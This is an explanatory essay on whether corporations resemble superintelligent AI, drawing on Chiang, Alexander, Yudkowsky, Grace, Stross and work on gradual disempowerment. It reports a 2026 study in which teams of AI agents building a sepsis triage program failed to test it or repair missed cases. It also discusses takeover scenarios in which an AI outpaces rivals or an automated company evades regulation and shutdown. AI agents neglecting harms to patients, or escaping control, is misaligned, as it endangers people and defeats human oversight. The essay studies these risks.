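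In one task the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

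In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager split it into eight parts and gave each to a different agent, and the eight agents couldn't message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest.

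Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. The teams were less likely to test the finished program and notice that it was missing patients. When an agent on a team did notice, it was less likely to try to fix the problem, which often lay outside its assignment. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was about 24 points, but it fell to about 4 once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a repair.

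Anyone who has worked in a large office will recognize this problem and its remedies. The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help.

When the agents in the study built a program to recommend news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less well. All the models came from one company, and the study measured which goal the agents favored, not how capable they were. It extends work by Shen and colleagues, who concluded earlier in 2026 that AI organizations are more effective than individual agents but less aligned with what people want.

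The result matters to Alexander's argument because it shows that dividing up work causes problems even among agents with shared values. Each agent saw its own part of the task and had its own conversation, so none of them considered the whole problem unless that was its assigned job. An AI system can avoid this by giving the whole task to one agent, as the experiment did in its other version, but a company can do so only when the task is small enough for one employee.

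### How separate AI is from the organizations that made it

AI systems needed human science to reach the mathematical results, but that doesn't mean human science did the new thinking. Someone who thinks science is a superintelligence could still credit science with these results, because the systems learned from papers, textbooks and programs that people had written over generations. Human mathematicians also learn from earlier work, though, and people still credit Andrew Wiles with proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

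People also chose and clarified many of the questions. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom curated a list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. The status of 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier and only then came to light. Progress on an obscure list can therefore partly mean finding existing solutions. This is less of a worry for djbinder's count, because mathematicians would probably have noticed a solution to one of their 100 most-discussed problems.

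The companies are harder to separate from their systems. OpenAI includes its computers under Benthall's definition, so OpenAI solved the problems and corporations became much better at mathematics in 2026. If corporations don't use AI, as Miles assumes, they hardly improved at all. The timing suggests that the models made most of the difference, since companies, universities and journals had existed throughout the previous three decades, when progress was far slower. But AI companies also directed money and computing power at famous problems on a scale that mathematics departments never could. None of these results tests a system that has to choose its own problems and pay for its own computers.

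## What the comparison with corporations shows about AI risk

People can learn something about AI from corporations even if corporations aren't superintelligences. In his 2018 reply to Chiang, Alexander expected corporations and superintelligences to be alike in some ways. Evolution relentlessly optimizes for one thing, reproductive fitness, as capitalism does for money and politics for electability. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, so in a sense the company knows it too, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander thought a superintelligence would probably also understand what people value without caring about it. He and Chiang disagreed about what this implies.

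### Are corporations the real danger?

This view is older than the essay that made it popular. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) called the risk of a robot takeover very small. Kuipers thought people should pay more attention to corporations, artificial agents that already owned property, signed contracts and went to court.

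Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them and eventually destroys civilization so that it can cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang suggests that technologists take it seriously because they are used to companies that behave the same way, growing as fast as they can and crushing competitors until they have a monopoly.

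Chiang says the strawberry AI and corporations both lack insight, the ability to recognize patterns in one's own behavior. Most adults have at some point asked whether what they were doing was a good idea, but the strawberry AI never does. The people in charge of a corporation presumably could, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it, and it pushes them to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides. One of his examples is Uber, which needed more drivers with new cars. It persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang wanted companies to rethink how they practice capitalism, not to abandon it.

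Alexander objected to using the comparison as evidence about whether AI superintelligence is possible, calling this "a really weird thing to do with an analogy". People compare the Pentagon's budget to a black hole, but nobody thought this was relevant when astronomers were unsure whether black holes existed. Fusion power is a closer parallel, because a fusion reactor and a star work in similar ways. Someone could point out the similarities and declare that stars are the real fusion power plants, but this wouldn't show that engineers will never build a fusion reactor.

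Alexander also objected to Chiang's claim that Silicon Valley was projecting its own faults onto machines. As a psychiatrist, he was reluctant to assume that even a patient was projecting unless he knew them very well. The claim doesn't fit the history either, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory of AI risk before the technology industry took an interest in it.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One said that Chiang's argument was really about capitalism, which Chiang considered dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires consider AI dangerous. That argument isn't one against AI risk. Another reader pointed out that it even works better if AI risk is real, because if fears of AI are silly and capitalism is like the AI that people fear, then fears of capitalism may be silly too.

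Chiang did dismiss the risk. According to Lloyd, the essay's original title said that the real danger to civilization was runaway capitalism, not AI. Chiang also wrote that the fears were probably genuine but didn't necessarily reflect a real threat. So Alexander read him correctly, but his reply doesn't answer Chiang's complaints about companies, because what happens with AI has no bearing on whether Uber's loans were predatory.

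When a reader remarked that Alexander hadn't answered Chiang on the substance, he wrote, "If Chiang gets around to making an object level argument, I'll answer it." He meant an argument about AI itself rather than about the people who worry about it. This was slightly unfair, because Chiang's essay contains at least two short arguments of that kind.

One objection is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could just as easily be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that only proves theorems. A reader replied that if it could take any of a billion forms, it would be odd to assume most of them were safe to live with. Another added that a harmless theorem-prover in one laboratory wouldn't stop a different AI elsewhere from taking over the world.

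Chiang also found it odd that an AI could be clever enough to destroy civilization but unable to question its own plans. A commenter on the MetaFilter thread *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) answered that an AI that wanted only strawberries might well question its plan, but would conclude that turning the planet into a strawberry patch was a great idea, because it would have no reason to stop unless it wanted something else. This seems right, and it fits Chiang's claim that executives are capable of insight but have little reason to use it.

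Chiang later made a fuller case about AI itself in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". As Olsen describes it in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang argues that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. If he is right, that is a reason to doubt the risk regardless of how corporations behave.

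Yudkowsky says on Arbital that it is "derailing" to argue that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligences are harmless or sufficiently improbable. People can worry about both, and failures with one may be a warning about the other. Another MetaFilter commenter thought that years of economic study, political debates and pages of regulation had largely failed to align Facebook and Amazon with the public good, and that this was why aligning an AI would be hard. Someone else replied that society hadn't tried nearly hard enough, and suggested counting the lawyers on each side of a regulatory case.

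Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) tries to separate complaints about AI technology from complaints about capitalism. It treats a model that answers confidently without evidence as a technological problem. It attributes to capitalist incentives the questions of who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether it takes revenue from publishers. The division is useful, but the categories overlap, because the essay also blames developers for choosing to train models that flatter users, and they presumably have commercial reasons to do so. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) combines the two worries, describing both chatbots and corporations as morally indifferent optimizers and warning about a future in which the corporations steer the chatbots.

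### Would AI be no more dangerous than corporations?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used the comparison differently. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists weaknesses in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Grace says that existing powerful systems do things vastly beyond any individual's ability, pursue goals that clearly differ from humanity's, and seek power, but that people and other organized groups can handle the problems these systems cause.

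If great ability, a drive for power and the wrong goals were enough to cause a catastrophe, corporations should have caused one by now. Anyone who expects AI to cause one has to explain how else AI differs from corporations. This argument is stronger than noting that Intel hasn't destroyed the world.

Yudkowsky begins his answer by describing a fallacy he calls "precedented therefore harmless". It belongs to a family of bad arguments named after the supernova, because the same reasoning would make an exploding star sound safe. For example, someone could say that hydrogen bombs also release energy by fusion and people have managed to live with them. The argument fails because a supernova is much larger and whatever kept the bombs under control wouldn't work on a star.

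So it matters what has kept corporations under control. Besides their limited abilities, Yudkowsky points to the people inside them. Tobacco companies have sometimes acted like psychopaths towards the outside world, but their employees would still object to being turned into paperclips, as in the standard example of a misaligned AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders at once, though he can imagine a board of directors somehow trapping itself into pressing a button that would turn everyone, including its own members, into paperclips.

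A corporation also has to deal with rivals, governments, trading partners and a public whose people think as fast as its own. If a company had a competitor's chief executive assassinated, the people who arranged it would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to others. An AI with a big enough lead might have nothing to fear from anyone and no need to trade. Yudkowsky imagines an AI project two months ahead of the next one. If its AI thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, it can do about 167 years' worth of thinking in those two months.

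Alexander's readers argued over whether markets would restrain an AI as they restrain firms. One pointed out that a paperclip manufacturer stops when extra paperclips no longer sell at a profit, whereas the hypothetical AI has no such signal. Another asked what stops a company from maximizing profit, and someone replied, "Other companies." A third thought an AI would be in the same position as a firm, since it would have to pay for its servers and the Earth already belongs to somebody. That holds if the AI has to buy what it needs, but much less if it can steal it or take it by force.

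One reader observed that a lone person very rarely beats a large corporation. Those who do usually have lawyers who persuade a court to use the power of the state, or they lead a boycott. The record that Grace finds reassuring is therefore mostly one of organizations restraining each other. It is good evidence about a future with many roughly equal AIs and functioning governments, but poor evidence about one in which a single AI gets far ahead. Yudkowsky's argument is also conditional on such a lead, and he says its size depends on how much an AI gains from investing in its own intelligence.

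### Precedents for controlling powerful agents

Yudkowsky also commented on the AI Impacts article about human institutions, arguing that corporations are not superintelligences because they fail his test of instrumental efficiency. The respondent agreed that corporations probably come nowhere near the limit of how dangerous a superintelligence could be, but said they might still provide historical examples of people trying to constrain, in advance, agents with considerable power and autonomy. The respondent also treated efficiency as relative, so the most useful cases would be those where a group tried to restrain a future institution that would become better at strategy than the group was.

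A constitution is an obvious candidate, and another commenter suggested studying states for this reason, though he noted that constitutions often fail. AI Impacts also asked whether people can control a group only by making it think less well, or whether some controls keep working as the group gets smarter. This seems the right question, because people who pay for a capable agent would dislike a control that makes it less capable. AI Impacts also warned that some methods wouldn't transfer to AI. For example, a fence can stop people from spreading but is unlikely to be as reliable against software.

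Charles Stross gave a more detailed history in "Dude, you broke the Future!", a keynote at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) grouped him with Chiang, and both accuse Musk of not noticing that his fears describe companies like his own. But Stross (2017) was more interested in what the history of corporations, which he called "very old, very slow AIs", could teach about newer AIs. He saw little evidence that human-like AI was coming soon and dismissed the singularity as a religious idea. He instead expected software tools that improve themselves in ways nobody understands.

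His main example is the car. A carmaker's stated goal is to sell cars, but it also has to make money to survive, and it may do this by changing the rules instead of the product. Carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers form a system that he says kills about 1.25 million people a year in accidents. Regulation has made the system much less deadly than it might be. Seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s, and cars in the 1970s had no crumple zones, which absorb the force of a crash.

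Stross describes two ways regulation fails. In regulatory capture, an industry gains control of its regulator, often because few people outside the industry understand it well enough to do the job. In regulatory lag, the technology changes faster than the law. A European rule on website cookies, the small files that sites use to track visitors, would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but it arrived in 2011, when sites already had other ways to track people. Uber was eight years old when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

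Stross concluded that the law would do even worse against true AIs than against corporations, because AIs would evolve too fast for it. This supports Alexander's side. Regulators fall behind corporations even though both consist of people who think at the same speed, so regulating something faster would probably be harder. When he delivered the talk, Stross admitted that he had no answer to this problem.

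Lawyers see another possible precedent in the corporation's status as a legal person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) asks why, if the law could recognize corporations as persons to make commerce easier, it shouldn't recognize intelligent machines to make them accountable. But it notes that corporations are made up of humans, so their decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. If a court can't find a person responsible for an AI's decision, it has nobody to imprison, and a fine only works if the AI cares about money.

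### Companies without people

All these precedents assume that the company has people in it. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, Alexander had already considered what might happen without them.

Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but nearly everyone involved wants the profit for some other reason.

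Now the company replaces the inventor with a program that designs batteries, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent algorithm. Each decision makes sense if it raises profits. Then an investment fund run by software buys the company, which starts making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing, and might even mine other planets, without benefiting anyone.

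Alexander wasn't sure that this could happen. The first companies must sell to people, and later ones can sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should end with a human. The same goes for investors. He thought of two ways this could fail. A company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel might trade with each other forever. Or there might be a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a human customer, each serving its own customers slightly badly. If every layer were 99% faithful to its customers, the hundredth would be only about 37% faithful to the human.

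Alexander was more confident about the effect on regulation. Companies already look for loopholes, and they sometimes take over their regulators. A fully automated company would have only the ethical qualms that somebody had programmed into it, and working out how to program them is the problem of aligning AI. If Brazil banned companies from paving over the Amazon, a superintelligent company would look for a way around the ban. It might also be impossible to shut down. Alexander described a ride-sharing app that takes payment in bitcoin and pays strangers to run its software, so it could keep running even if the government arrested the programmer.

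At this point it doesn't matter much whether the danger is capitalism or AI, since the company is the AI. The company also no longer has the employees who, according to Yudkowsky, would refuse to go along with a catastrophe. Some of Alexander's readers made a similar connection when they discussed Chiang. One thought corporate motives might be the main part of the AI problem, because the most likely builders of a dangerous AI were companies that cared mostly about money.

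Alexander didn't expect this future. He thought a superintelligence would probably emerge suddenly in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. One reader objected that several billion consumers couldn't simply disappear, and that the economy could be automated only as fast as people put AIs in charge of things.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a related argument that doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI's abilities. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to look after human interests, and people lose much of the influence needed to correct this. On this view, the reader's point about speed is only partly reassuring, because people might hand over control voluntarily,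 one sensible decision at a time, as the owners of the battery company did.

An automated company wouldn't necessarily pursue its goal single-mindedly, either. In 2026 experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of AI agents with a shared goal still neglected problems outside their own assignments. A company staffed by such agents could keep some of the faults of a bureaucracy while losing the human employees who might object.
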